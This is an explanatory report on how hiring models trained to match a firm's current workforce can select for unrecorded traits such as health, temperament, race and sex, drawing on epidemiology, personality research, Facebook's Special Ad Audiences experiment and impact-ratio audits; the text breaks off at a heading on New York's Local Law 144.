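# Detecting unintended selection criteria in hiring models trained to match an existing workforce

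## How a hiring model is trained to match a workforce

A hiring model is a computer program that scores job applicants. Employers use the scores to decide whom to interview, whom to reject and whose application to open first. *Fairness and Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, a survey of the field by Fabris, Baranowska and colleagues (2023), reports that the average job posting draws more than 100 candidates. That volume explains much of the demand for hiring models.

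A matching model scores applicants by their resemblance to a firm's existing or high-rated employees. It derives its scoring rules from records about those employees, whereas some other hiring software applies rules that a person wrote, such as that a delivery driver must hold a licence.

An applicant is someone seeking the job, and an incumbent is someone who already holds it. The input data, written x, are everything the model receives about one person, such as words on a resume, questionnaire answers, reaction times in a computer game, or measurements from a recorded video. The target variable is the recorded outcome that the developer trains the model to predict, such as being an incumbent or having a high rating. The score, s(x), is the number the model outputs.

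During training, the developer supplies past cases that include the inputs and the target variable, and the program adjusts its internal weights until its scores match the recorded outcomes. The developer then runs the finished model on applicants, whose outcomes are still unknown. Brookings' *Challenges for mitigating bias in algorithmic hiring* describes a simple example in which the past cases are current employees' resumes and sales numbers. The program finds keywords that successful employees tend to use, without anyone specifying how many points each keyword earns.

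### Four designs

The most direct way to build a matching model is to train a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, to tell incumbents apart from a comparison pool of other people. Its score is an estimate of

s(x) = P(incumbent | x),

the probability that a person with inputs x belongs to the incumbent group. Let π be the share of incumbents in the training data, f₁(x) the frequency of inputs x among incumbents and f₀(x) their frequency in the comparison pool. Bayes' rule then gives

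s(x) / (1 − s(x)) = [π / (1 − π)] × [f₁(x) / f₀(x)].

The first factor is the same for every applicant, so their ranking depends only on the second factor, which is how much more common their inputs are among incumbents than in the pool.

Suppose the training data hold 100 incumbents and 100 people from the pool. Thirty incumbents mention a team sport on their resumes, and ten people in the pool do. Of the 40 people who mention a sport, 30 are incumbents, so a model with only this input gives them a score of 0.75. Of the 160 who mention none, 70 are incumbents, so their score is about 0.44. Playing a sport may have taught these employees to cooperate. Alternatively, the hiring manager may have played, the firm may recruit at a university where many students play, or athletic people may last longer on the night shift. The scores would be the same in each case, because the training objective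 rewards any input that distinguishes incumbents from the pool, whatever the reason.

The formula is an idealisation, because real classifiers weigh many inputs, learn from limited data, and often output a ranking score that is not a true probability. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes an audit of a commercial system in which the incumbent group typically holds only 50 to 100 high performers. In a group that small, some of the differences from the pool will be due to chance. The choice of pool also matters, because the ratio depends on f₀ as much as on f₁. If a firm in one city compares its staff with people from the whole country, any sign that an applicant lives in that city will raise the score.

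A second design drops the comparison pool and predicts s(x) = E[rating | x, incumbent], the average rating to expect of an incumbent with inputs x. The ratings can come from supervisors, sales figures or other records the firm keeps. This model learns what separates better-rated employees from worse-rated ones, which can be quite different from what separates employees from outsiders. If every incumbent has a degree, the classifier in the first design will reward degrees heavily, while the rating model cannot learn anything about them. The rating model also cannot learn how the people the firm turned away would have performed, because the firm has no ratings for them. Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring*, point out that predicting success from current employees inherently tilts the search toward people who resemble earlier hires. A developer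 can combine the two designs by restricting the incumbent group in the first design to employees with high ratings.

The third design is a similarity search. Ha-Thuc, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *From Query-By-Keyword to Query-By-Example*, describe one that LinkedIn built because recruiters found it easier to name a good employee than to write a good query. The recruiter supplies one to three "ideal candidates", who can simply be existing members of the team. The system extracts job titles, skills, companies and industries from their profiles and builds a query. For skills, it first estimates how expert each LinkedIn member is in each of more than 35,000 skills, including skills that the member never listed, by looking at which skills tend to occur together across the membership. It then adds up the estimates over the set of ideal candidates, IC,

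f(skill) = Σ expertise(c, skill), summed over each c in IC,

and keeps the skills with the highest totals. The recruiter sees the query and can delete anything irrelevant from it. That makes this design easier to inspect than the first two, though only in part: the ranking also uses direct measures of resemblance to the ideal candidates, such as the similarity of their career paths, and those do not appear in the query.

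LinkedIn's similarity search takes example people as its input, but its ranking function still had to be trained on a target variable. The engineers used records of older keyword searches. For each search, they treated one to three of the people the recruiter had paid to message as the ideal candidates, and counted the others the recruiter had messaged as the best results. The ranking function therefore learned from recruiters' decisions to make contact. Zhao and Wei (2026), in *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 works on recruitment systems, warn that behavioural records of this kind mix up exposure, preference and qualification. A recruiter may have skipped a person because they were unsuitable, or may never have scrolled far enough to see them.

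The fourth design needs no training on the firm's workforce. A recruiter instructs a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce text, to find people like the current staff. The model turns the instruction into criteria and uses them to search for, compare or rank candidates. LinkedIn now offers one such tool, Hiring Assistant, worldwide. It helps recruiters develop their criteria from candidate profiles, according to Recruiting News Network's *LinkedIn's first agent Hiring Assistant expands availability globally after first year*. The example employee can also be fictional. Zhao and Wei describe a system that generates a hypothetical resume for each job to serve as a reference.

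An instruction in ordinary words leaves much of the selection criterion open. *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026) compares two systems given the request "find ML engineers transitioning to research roles in biotech". A general web-searching agent returned five people. The paper's own system, which first turns the request into explicit requirements, returned 46, and none of the five was among them. The comparison comes from the builders of the second system, so it is weak evidence about which system is better, but it illustrates how much the software can determine the selection criterion when the recruiter's words stay the same. No one sets the weights that a language model gives to education, experience or an applicant's name either. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) presents a model with synthetic candidate profiles to test which attributes it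 relies on.

### The target variable sets the criterion

The choice of target variable determines who counts as a good employee, though to a developer it can look like a technical detail about which column in the personnel database to predict.

Hiring models with the same inputs and algorithm can favour different people if they are trained to predict different outcomes. In a hypothetical call centre, Ana sells the most but leaves after eight months. Ben sells an average amount and stays for six years. Carla sells less than either, but her supervisor gives her the best review in the office. A model trained to predict sales rates people like Ana highest, one trained on length of service rates people like Ben highest, and one trained on reviews rates people like Carla highest.

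*FairTargetSim* (Gala, Phillips-Brown and colleagues, 2024) is a simulator that lets users test how the definition of a good employee affects whom a hiring model selects. The user sets sliders for how much five cognitive traits, including memory, attention and reasoning, matter in a good employee, then sets them again differently. The program applies each definition to real results from a battery of eleven cognitive tests, labels 100 people from the top 15% as "good" employees, and trains one model per definition. The two models often differ a lot in the gender, age, education and nationality of the people they select. Because the test data and the type of model stay the same, these differences can be traced to the definitions. But since users invent the definitions, the simulator doesn't measure how large the differences are at actual firms.

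In practice, the definition is usually less explicit than a set of sliders. Gala and colleagues note that employers often just point to a group of current employees they consider good, and the developer trains the model to find people who share their traits. No one records why the employer chose that group. Raghavan and colleagues found that vendors generally let their clients choose the outcome, such as performance reviews, sales or retention. Many firms keep poor records of performance, so the criterion may be whatever their database happens to contain.

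No available outcome is neutral. Reviews are subjective, and Brookings points out that a model that accurately predicts biased reviews will reproduce the bias while passing an accuracy check. Length of service can also reflect bias, although it looks more objective. Fabris and colleagues observe that workers from groups that suffer more harassment and discrimination on the job may leave sooner. A model trained to maximise length of service can then penalise applicants from those groups for how earlier employers and colleagues treated people like them.

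### Three questions that people run together

Brookings uses the example of a resume model that gives higher scores to applicants who played lacrosse. Experience in team sports might well correlate with good teamwork. Lacrosse players also tend to be affluent white men, so the model may favour applicants from that group.

A protected attribute is a characteristic on the basis of which the law forbids or limits discrimination. In the United States, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin, and the Americans with Disabilities Act covers disability. A latent trait is a property of applicants that influences the data but is not recorded in them. For example, family wealth influences which sports a person plays. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that stands in for a trait the model does not receive. In the example, the word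 "lacrosse" is a proxy for wealth, race and sex. An unintended criterion is a trait that changes the model's scores although nobody chose it as a reason to select applicants.

Someone who asks whether such a model "selects for wealth" may be asking whether the data contains information about wealth, whether the model uses that information, or whether anyone intended the model to use it. Each question needs different evidence.

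Training data can record a trait directly or contain only proxies for it. In *Essential Work*, Rieke, Janardan and colleagues applied for entry-level jobs at 15 very large US employers in 2020 and 2021 and noted what each application asked for. Thirteen employers invited applicants to state their sex and race, but only six invited them to disclose a disability. Five gave personality tests, with items such as whether most people can be trusted. Application records would therefore lack information on disability at nine of these firms and on temperament at ten, unless another input revealed it, as rich inputs often do. For example, Raghavan and colleagues note that facial expressions in a video interview may carry information about an applicant's mental and physical health.

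To establish whether the model uses the trait, one has to examine how its scores behave, because a list of inputs is not enough. Rieke and colleagues saw every question that the employers put to applicants and still could not tell how, or whether, the answers affected anyone's ranking. A model can use a trait only if its inputs contain some trace of it, but many such traces have no effect on its scores. For example, a video may reveal an applicant's sex even though the scores do not depend on it. Auditors therefore measure proxy capacity (how well a trait can be recovered from a proxy) separately from proxy use (how far the scores depend on that proxy).

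Whether a criterion is intended depends on what people wanted, and the evidence for that is in contracts, emails and job analyses. A model may use criteria that nobody intended and fail to use ones that were intended. For example, an employer that wants conscientious staff may choose length of service as the target variable and get a model that gives higher scores mostly to applicants who live near the office. Conscientiousness is then an intended criterion that the model doesn't use, and a short commute is an unintended one that it does. An unintended criterion can still be lawful, and even useful for the job.

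The confusion has practical consequences because people often mistake an answer to one question for an answer to another. Brookings reports that vendors typically avoid explicit discrimination by leaving race and sex out of the model's inputs. Leaving them out doesn't establish whether proxies for them affect the scores.

### How common these models are

Nobody seems to have counted matching models specifically, and the nearest figures cover AI in hiring generally. SHRM, an association of human-resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025 for *The State of AI in HR 2026*. In that survey, 39% said their human-resources departments had adopted AI, and 27% reported its use in recruiting, more than in any other area of their work. Adoption in human resources rises to 60% at the largest organisations, which also process the most applicants. SHRM lists resume parsing among the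 routine uses and matching candidates to jobs among the more advanced ones. The second category is broader than matching models, since it can also include software that compares a resume with a job description without using data on current employees.

For Europe, there is only a rough upper limit on the share of businesses that use AI to hire. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI for any purpose, up from 7.7% in 2021, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The limit is rough because some firms may not know that their software contains AI.

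The best count of hiring tools that learn from a client's own workforce dates from April 2019, when Raghavan and colleagues examined the websites of 18 vendors of algorithmic assessments. They found that eight vendors built assessments on data from the client's past and current employees. The count doesn't show how many applicants were assessed this way, and it predates hiring tools based on large language models, but it shows that training on a client's employees was an ordinary commercial practice by then.

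An auditor cannot tell from the list of inputs which traits change an applicant's score in a model trained to match a workforce, because they may include traits that nobody chose or recorded. The auditor needs another way to find these traits, as well as evidence of whether the job requires them or the law forbids selecting on them.

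## Which traits a workforce carries and how a model can pick them up

An auditor looking for traits that nobody recorded can start with the workforce instead of the inputs. Except by chance, such a trait affects a classifier's scores only if incumbents differ from the comparison pool in that trait and the inputs carry some trace of it. So the auditor can ask how the firm's staff came to differ from its applicants, then list for testing the differences that would show up in a resume, a recording or a game. An experiment on Facebook's advertising tools gives some idea of how well a real matching system can use such traces.

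### Health

Employed people are healthier, on average, than the population they come from. Epidemiologists call this the healthy worker effect, and it can hide the harm that dust or radiation does to a workforce. It also gives auditors evidence that a workforce can carry a trait the employer never listed as a requirement.

*Healthy worker effect phenomenon* describes the two main parts of the healthy worker effect. The healthy hire effect arises because employers turn away people who are visibly ill or at high risk, especially when labour is plentiful. The healthy worker survivor effect arises because people whose health fails tend to change jobs or retire early, leaving healthier staff behind.

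Two modest differences of this kind can combine into a larger one, even if nobody at the firm intends it. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a warehouse and 100 of them have a chronic illness. The firm hires 20% of the healthy applicants and 15% of the ill ones, which gives 180 and 15 new staff. Two years later, 80% of the healthy recruits and 60% of the ill ones are still there, or 144 and 9 people. Illness has fallen from 10% of applicants to about 6% of incumbents. A classifier trained on equal numbers of incumbents and applicants, with illness as its only input, would give ill applicants a score of 0.37 and the others 0.51.

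Thygesen, Hvidtfeldt and colleagues (2011), in *Quantification of the healthy worker effect*, measured the effect among Danish electricians, because the trade has no generally acknowledged occupational disease to confuse the comparison. They used national registers to follow men aged 26 to 56, three years at a time. Men who worked as electricians both at the start and two years later died in the third year at 0.60 times the rate of the general population, after adjustment for age and calendar year. Men who had left the trade by the second year died at 1.90 times the general rate. For men who had entered it in between, the ratio was 0.90, but that figure is based on only 25 deaths and is compatible with values from 0.61 to 1.34. The evidence that ill electricians leave the trade is therefore much better than the evidence that healthy people enter it.

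The registers also show that electricians who spent more than 91 days of a year on sick leave were less likely to be working as electricians the following year. Their odds were about a ninth of the odds for colleagues who had kept working. For electricians receiving incapacity benefits, the odds were a fiftieth.

For an auditor, the most useful result is that electricians had the same mortality as carpenters, bricklayers and the construction industry as a whole. The large health difference appeared only in comparison with the general population. Whether a matching model picks up health likewise depends on its comparison pool. If a developer compares a firm's electricians with a sample of all adults, health may well separate the groups. (Sex would separate them far better, since the registers held 29,613 male electricians and 200 female ones.) If the pool consists of working electricians who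 applied for the same job, their health may differ little from that of the firm's electricians. The auditor therefore needs to know who was in the pool before putting health on the list, and should be most suspicious of pools that include many people out of work.

The advantage also faded with time. With a gap of three years or more between the employment record and the deaths, Thygesen and colleagues found mortality comparable to the general population's. Being in work seems to be a better sign of a person's current health than of their long-term health. A model trained on current staff could therefore give a lower score to an applicant who is recovering from an illness but may have the same prospects as anyone else.

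"Health" is too broad an entry for the list, because a workforce can have a much lower death rate than the general population and about the same cancer rate. *Healthy worker hire and survivor effects* (Lee, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) reports on 93,918 South Korean medical radiation workers. Of these, 1,831 died, compared with about 4,070 expected at national rates for their age and sex. The ratio of actual to expected deaths, called the standardised mortality ratio, was 0.44 for men and 0.53 for women. The corresponding ratio for new cancer cases was 0.97 overall and 1.11 for women.

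This may be partly because many cancers appear long after hiring, with no signs an employer could notice at the time. Thygesen and colleagues cite earlier work in which the healthy worker effect was strongest for diseases of the heart, lungs and digestive system and weak for cancers. The Korean figures also reflect more than selection. The group included many physicians, and Lee and colleagues point out that medical workers have healthier habits and better access to care. Some of what looks like health in such a workforce probably reflects wealth and education, and a model could pick up those traits instead.

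The size of the effect varies a lot between workforces, and sometimes it reverses. *Health status of male steel workers at an electric arc furnace* gives 0.70 to 0.85 as the usual mortality ratio for white men in jobs without special hazards, but the steelworkers' ratio was 1.13, with wide uncertainty. Mortality among Hamburg's fire fighters, who have to pass health checks to be hired, was about 20% below that of the reference population, according to *Mortality and life expectancy of professional fire fighters in Hamburg, Germany*. Across the groups of workers reviewed in *Occupational Exposure to Talc Increases the Risk of Lung Cancer*, the ratio ran from 0.75 in an Austrian study to 1.78 in a Chinese one. The work itself may have made people ill, so a high ratio doesn't show that a firm hired ill people. But an auditor still can't assume that a workforce is healthy, and should check the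 firm's own records of sick leave, medical checks at hiring and reasons for leaving.

Those records are also more relevant to hiring than death rates are. An applicant with depression or chronic back pain is unlikely to die within three years, so mortality studies are little help in comparing how common such conditions are among staff and applicants.

### Temperament

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the equivalent theory for personality in 1987. In his attraction-selection-attrition theory, organisations come to consist of similar people because people are drawn to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations choose people who resemble those already there, and those who fit badly leave. Jackson and Chung, in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, quote his claim that people's attributes are "the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior".

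The selection step can be crude. In *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera found that shared culture, particularly lifestyle markers, affected how employers judged candidates. In an example from The New York Times' *Guess Who Doesn't Fit In at Work*, a partner who followed the Boston Red Sox argued for rejecting a candidate for being a Yankees fan. Some former athletes felt that only other athletes fit in. A model trained on the people such employers hired would probably learn to favor résumés that mention college rowing.

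It is harder to say whether this process makes people across a whole organisation similar in personality. The usual measure is the share of the total variance in a trait that comes from differences between organisations' averages rather than differences among colleagues. The first large test, *Personality and organizations* (Schneider, Smith and colleagues, 1998), compared the Myers-Briggs results of about 13,000 managers from 142 organisations in the United States and found that personality differed significantly between organisations. The Myers-Briggs questionnaire places people on four scales, such as extraversion against introversion. According to the summary in *Testing the Homogeneity Hypothesis of Personality*, organisations accounted for 24% of the variance, or 16% after controlling for industry.

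That later paper repeated the exercise with 2,745 managers from 165 organisations in 30 European countries, and got far smaller figures. The organisation explained between 0.34% and 4.08% of the variance, depending on the scale. More than 92% lay between individuals on every scale. On two of the scales, managers within the same organisation agreed more than chance would produce in about a third of organisations, and on the other two they did so in only about a tenth.

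Some of the gap may come from how the figures were calculated. The American test took the four scales together, while the European analysis gave a figure for each one. If the 24% is a joint figure, four unrelated scales with about 6.6% each would be enough to produce it, because 1 − 0.934⁴ ≈ 0.24. The European analysis also separated the influence of countries from that of organisations. Its figures are the safer guide for an auditor, though they come from managers on leadership courses, with an average of fewer than 17 per organisation.

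A deeper problem with the older studies is that they compared organisations' averages. Oh, Han and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do birds of a feather flock, fly, and continue to fly together* that averages can differ widely even when the people within each organisation vary as much as ever. They followed the process over several waves of data and found that selection did most to make people within an organisation similar, while attraction did most to make organisations different from one another.

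The evidence for the last step, attrition, is mixed. Denton (1999), in *The Attraction-Selection-Attrition Model of Organizational Behavior and the Homogeneity of Managerial Personality*, found less variation in personality among employees with longer service, but also found that groups with longer average service varied more in extraversion. *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* reports no relationship between similarity on a temperament survey and leaving the organisation.

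Occupations seem to sort people by temperament more than individual employers do. Satterwhite, Fleenor and colleagues studied 6,582 incumbents in eight organisations and eight occupations, and found more similarity within occupations than within organisations (*A case for homogeneity of personality at the occupational level*). The largest study, *Personality Profiles of 263 Occupations* (Anni, Vainik and Mõttus, 2024), compared 68,540 people on the Big Five, the broad traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. After controlling for age and gender, occupation explained 2% to 7% of the variance in these traits, and up to 12% in some narrower ones. Ratings of 19,989 people by someone who knew them gave the same range for the broad traits, so the differences don't come only from how people describe themselves. A smaller Estonian study, *Ametite isiksuseprofiilid*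 (Murumets, 2026), found 3% to 11% for the broad traits.

If the comparison pool is a cross-section of the population, the model can learn the temperament typical of the occupation. If everyone in the pool already does that kind of work, the model can learn only the employer's own share, which was at most 4% in the European data.

Time in the job can also make colleagues resemble one another. Rossetti, Biemann and Dlouhy (2025), in *The Emergence of Similar Personalities in Similar Occupations*, used a German survey that measured the same people's personalities repeatedly between 2005 and 2017. People with similar personalities joined similar occupations, those who differed from their colleagues were more likely to leave, and those who stayed grew more alike. All three effects were real but tiny. In 2005, two people in the same occupation were 22.83 points apart on a personality-distance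 scale from 0 to 90, compared with 23.43 for pairs from the whole sample. Personality, age and gender together explained only 0.2% to 0.3% of the differences in the occupations people joined.

Matching applicants to current employees can be unfair when those employees have become more alike through their work. If two years of dealing with customers make people more outgoing, employees will be more outgoing than applicants even if the firm ignored that trait when hiring. The model may then mark applicants down for lacking a trait they would have developed on the job.

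### How a slight difference becomes a strict criterion

Temperament can matter in a matching model even though these percentages are small. If the employer explains 4% of the variance in a trait, and the trait follows a bell curve, a typical firm's average lies about 0.2 standard deviations from the average of the pool. (About two thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the mean.) A randomly chosen incumbent will then be nearer the firm's end of the scale than a randomly chosen outsider about 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If the employer explains 12% of the variance, the figure rises to 60%.

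A hiring model ranks applicants, and ranking can turn a small difference between staff and applicants into a large one on the shortlist. Suppose a firm's staff are on average 0.2 standard deviations more extraverted than its applicants, and the model has found no other difference between the two groups. It will then rank applicants by extraversion alone. If the firm interviews the top tenth, the interviewees will average about 1.75 standard deviations above the applicant mean, far more extraverted than the current staff.

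Real models have other inputs, which dilute the effect. But the weight a trait receives depends on how predictive it is compared with those inputs, which may be weak predictors when applicants have similar qualifications. Auditors should be most wary of small differences in temperament in jobs where nearly every applicant is qualified.

Similarity among staff can also become a criterion, even when staff and applicants have the same average. Suppose both groups have the same mean level of caution, but the standard deviation is 0.9 among incumbents and 1 in the applicant pool. The ratio that drives the model's score, frequency among incumbents divided by frequency in the pool, is then 1.11 for an applicant of average caution and 0.70 for one who is two pool standard deviations above or below average. The model therefore penalises both very cautious and very bold applicants. An auditor who compared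 only the average caution of selected and rejected applicants would miss this.

### Whether application data carry these traits

A difference between staff and applicants is harmless if the model cannot detect it. Some employers give applicants a personality test, which provides the model with direct information about personality. Cases are more difficult when an input collected for another purpose reveals the trait.

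Work history is the simplest example, and even a basic model can use it. The Danish electricians who went on long sick leave were very likely to be out of the trade the next year. On a resume, that would appear as a gap or a change of occupation. Gaps have many other causes, such as raising children, redundancy or study, so a gap is weak evidence of illness in any one case. But a model that rewards unbroken employment will, on average, lower the scores of people who have been seriously ill.

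There is evidence that ordinary online behaviour contains information about personality. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) describes work in which Michal Kosinski and three colleagues estimated the personalities of Facebook users from the posts they liked and the words they used. The method avoids a flaw in questionnaires. People judge themselves against their friends, so the most outgoing member of a quiet circle may report being an extravert. This flaw also makes accuracy figures harder to interpret, since researchers usually score a prediction by its agreement with a questionnaire, and some disagreements will come from inaccurate questionnaire answers.

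An auditor shouldn't assume that a result from social media holds for cover letters. These Facebook users produced their data over a long period and without an employer in mind, whereas a cover letter is short, follows conventions and is written to impress. If the applicant used a language model to write it, the wording may reveal little about the applicant.

Weak signals are also hard to detect because most training groups are small. Suppose a feature of people's writing correlates with extraversion at 0.3, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If incumbents are 0.2 standard deviations more extraverted than the pool, they will differ on this feature by only 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 standard deviations. With 100 incumbents and 100 outsiders, chance alone typically produces a difference of about 0.14. The developer would need about 2,200 people in each group for a difference of 0.06 to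 be twice as large as the difference chance typically produces.

So a model built on 100 employees is unlikely to learn the workforce's true personality tendencies from such text, but it may learn false ones. If those 100 people happen to use more exclamation marks than the applicant pool, the model can reward exclamation marks, and whatever personality goes with them, even though the rest of the workforce doesn't share the habit. The affected applicants are still judged on an unintended criterion. At an employer with thousands of employees, a model could reliably learn the workforce's true tendencies from the same weak signal.

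Speech, video and games can reflect health more directly. An illness or medicine that affects the hands, eyes or alertness can change typing rhythm, cursor movement and reaction times. Depression may alter how a person speaks, and a stroke may alter how their face moves. These effects justify listing health as a suspect trait, but a slow response can equally come from age, an old laptop, a poor connection or unfamiliarity with games. The auditor should record these alternatives beside the trait, because a later test will have to distinguish between them.

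Accuracy figures from medical studies can mislead when applied to job applicants. These studies typically compare people who have a confirmed diagnosis with healthy volunteers, often in similar numbers. A hypothetical typing test that correctly classifies 80 of 100 patients and 80 of 100 volunteers could fairly be advertised as 80% accurate. Among 1,000 job applicants, of whom 20 have the illness, the same test would flag 16 of those 20 and 196 of the 980 who don't have it. Only 16 of the 212 people flagged, or 7.5%, would be ill.

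The test would probably do even worse in practice. Applicants with the illness may have milder symptoms than the patients did, or take medicine that controls them. They also use their own keyboards and are nervous. A developer might reasonably argue that a signal this poor can't amount to selection on health.

A test that is useless for diagnosing an individual can still put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose a model flags 80% of ill applicants and 20% of the rest, and lowers the score of everyone it flags. If the illness is rare, most of the applicants who lose points are well, but ill applicants are still four times as likely to lose them. The relevant figure for an audit is therefore how much the signal's distribution differs between real applicants with and without the trait, not the share of flagged applicants who have it.

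Missing data can reveal a disability more clearly than measured data. An applicant who dictates answers produces no typing rhythm, and one who uses a screen reader may produce no cursor movement. If the developer fills these blanks with a default value or a separate code, that value gives the model a fairly clean marker of disability. In a training group of 100 incumbents, there may be nobody with that marker, so it would appear in the training data only among outsiders. An auditor can check for this before running any statistical test by asking how the software handles blanks.

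### The Special Ad Audiences experiment

The best public demonstration that a system can match people on traits it doesn't receive comes from advertising. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool let advertisers upload a list of people, such as their customers, and assembled a much larger audience of users who shared "common qualities" with them. In 2018 the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook over discrimination in housing advertisements. Under the settlement of March 2019, Facebook built a modified version, Special Ad Audiences, for advertisements about housing, credit and jobs. Its algorithm did not consider users' age, gender, relationship status, religious views, school, political views, postal code or whom they were "interested in". It could still use country, region, profession, field of study and similarities in online behaviour.

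Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that "Don't See Color"*, tested whether removing those fields removed the bias. They compiled lists of people with known characteristics from the public voter records of New York and North Carolina, which state each voter's gender and age and, in North Carolina, race. They uploaded a list of, for example, 10,000 women and had Facebook build one audience with each version of the tool, each the size of 1% of the country's users. They ran the same bland advertisement for Google's search engine to both audiences and checked Facebook's statistics on who had seen it.

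Facebook doesn't report race or political affiliation, so the researchers estimated them from the overlap between audiences. They uploaded a second, much larger list of 900,000 voters from one group and noted how many of them Facebook said an advertisement could reach. Then they excluded everyone on that list from the new audience and noted how far its reach fell. In their worked example, 81,000 white voters were reachable, and excluding them cut an audience from 397,000 to 360,000. The missing 37,000 people are 46% of the reachable white voters. Repeating this with Black voters shows whether the audience included a larger share of one group than of the other.

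| People on the uploaded list | What the researchers measured | Lookalike Audiences | Special Ad Audiences |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | Women among those shown the ad | 96.1% | 91.2% |
| All men | Men among those shown the ad | over 99% | over 95% |
| All aged 18–24 | People aged 18–24 among those shown the ad | 88.7% | 88.3% |
| All aged 65 or over | People aged 65 or over among those shown the ad | 66.4% | 48.5% |
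| All Black | Share of known Black / white voters in the audience | 61.0% / 16.0% | 62.3% / 12.3% |
| All white | Share of known white / Black voters in the audience | 42.0% / 16.9% | 35.8% / 10.4% |
| All Democrats | Share of known Democrats / Republicans in the audience | 51.6% / 31.8% | 42.2% / 25.8% |
| All Republicans | Share of known Republicans / Democrats in the audience | 50.0% / 28.1% | 47.0% / 25.0% |

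Removing the field changed the result for gender by about five percentage points, or about six if the unmodified tool's figure is "over 97%", as the paper says elsewhere, instead of 96.1%. Removal made almost no difference for young people. It had more effect for older age groups, where the share of people in the same bracket as the list fell by up to 19 points, but people 65 or over were still the largest group in the audience built from a list of people that age.

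The racial results are less certain because the researchers knew the race of only a small part of each audience. Within that part, when the list contained only Black people, the modified tool was about five times as likely to include a given Black voter as a white one. The skew persisted when they repeated the test with 20 separate lists for each race, though it was slightly smaller than with the unmodified tool.

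The modified tool reproduced political affiliation less strongly. When given a list of Democrats, it included Democrats about 1.6 times as readily as Republicans, and when given a list of Republicans, it favored Republicans by a ratio of about 1.9. The most likely reason is that what people do on Facebook is less closely related to their party than to their race or gender. The same system, with the same amount of data about each person, can therefore reproduce one trait almost completely and another only in part, so an auditor has to measure each suspect trait separately.

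The researchers also varied the mix of people on the lists and found that the audience's mix did not simply match the list's. When 20% of the people on a list were aged 18 to 24 and 80% were 65 or over, 65% of those who saw the modified tool's advertisement were in the younger group. When a list had equal numbers of men and women, about 70% of those who saw the unmodified tool's advertisement were men.

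Part of this comes from a separate algorithm that decides who within an audience sees an advertisement. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that, with the audience held fixed, advertisements for supermarket jobs went 72% to women and those for jobs in artificial intelligence went 66% to men. The delivery algorithm can't explain why the two versions of the tool gave such similar results, since both carried the same advertisement, but it makes the delivery figures an imperfect measure of who was in each audience. Hiring software can also have two layers, with one program scoring applicants and another deciding which of them a recruiter sees first.

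The last test comes closest to hiring. The researchers played the part of Facebook as an employer that wants to advertise jobs to people like its current staff. They generated every possible address of two to five letters ending in @fb.com, more than 12 million, and Facebook matched 11,000 of them to users. For comparison, they uploaded random American telephone numbers until they had another 11,000 matches. They built a Special Ad audience from each list and ran the same job advertisement to both, at the same time and with the same budget.

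Men made up 88% of those who saw the advertisement in the audience modelled on Facebook's employees, compared with 54% in the audience modelled on random users. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%, and Californians made up 47%, compared with 2%. The settlement allowed this last difference because the tool could still use region. Nobody had asked for young men, and the list of employees the system received didn't include their age or gender, but it still found people who resembled them in both.

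The experiment shows that deleting a field doesn't stop a matching system from reproducing the trait when other data are correlated with it. Sapiezynski and colleagues say they aren't accusing Facebook of building the tool incorrectly or breaking the settlement. A tool that selects people with similar behaviour will also select people with similar characteristics wherever the two are correlated.

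The Facebook evidence does not demonstrate selection on health, because none of the lists had a measured difference in health. Most of the lists were also far more lopsided than any workforce is likely to be, with 100% women or 100% Republicans, whereas in the earlier warehouse example, 6% of staff and 10% of applicants were ill. Facebook could also draw on its users' online activity, while a hiring model may have only a two-page resume and ten minutes of games. Whether a hiring model can pick up such a small difference from so little data has to be tested on the model itself.

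In the employee test, the audience modelled on Facebook's staff may also have been healthier, calmer or more ambitious than the random one. Facebook's reports to advertisers broke the results down by age, gender and region, so they would not have shown a skew in health, calmness or ambition.

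## What a standard bias audit checks and why a model can pass it

Most bias audits of hiring software only compare how often a model passes applicants of each sex and race, so, like Facebook's reports to advertisers, they cannot show a skew in health. The calculation is simple, and New York City requires it for some employers.

### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

An auditor first calculates each group's selection rate, the number of members selected divided by the number who applied. The auditor then divides each rate by the highest group rate to get the impact ratio. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the regulation that New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection wrote for these audits, gives an example in which a model selects 667 of 1,390 male applicants and 555 of 1,181 female applicants. The selection rates are 48% and 47%, so the women's impact ratio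 is 0.98.

The four-fifths rule treats an impact ratio below 0.8 as a sign of adverse impact on the group with the lower rate. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which US federal agencies issued in 1978. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called it "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues note in *Auditing the Audits*.

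The rule ignores group size, which is one reason for caution. In the city's example, the model selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, an impact ratio of 0.79 against white men, the group selected most often. Selecting one more of these women would have raised the ratio to 0.90. Conversely, a ratio of 0.85 among 100,000 applicants passes the rule, although chance is very unlikely to explain a gap that large.

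The federal basis for these calculations is weakening. The EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw the guidelines for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. National Law Review reports that the EEOC projected in its agenda that it would take final action on part of them in November 2026, effective January 2027. In July 2026, the EEOC proposed abolishing the EEO-1 report, from which New York City takes its sex and race categories (EEOC, 2026). The city's rule contains its own formula for the impact ratio, so auditors there could still calculate it.

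### What Local Law 144 requires

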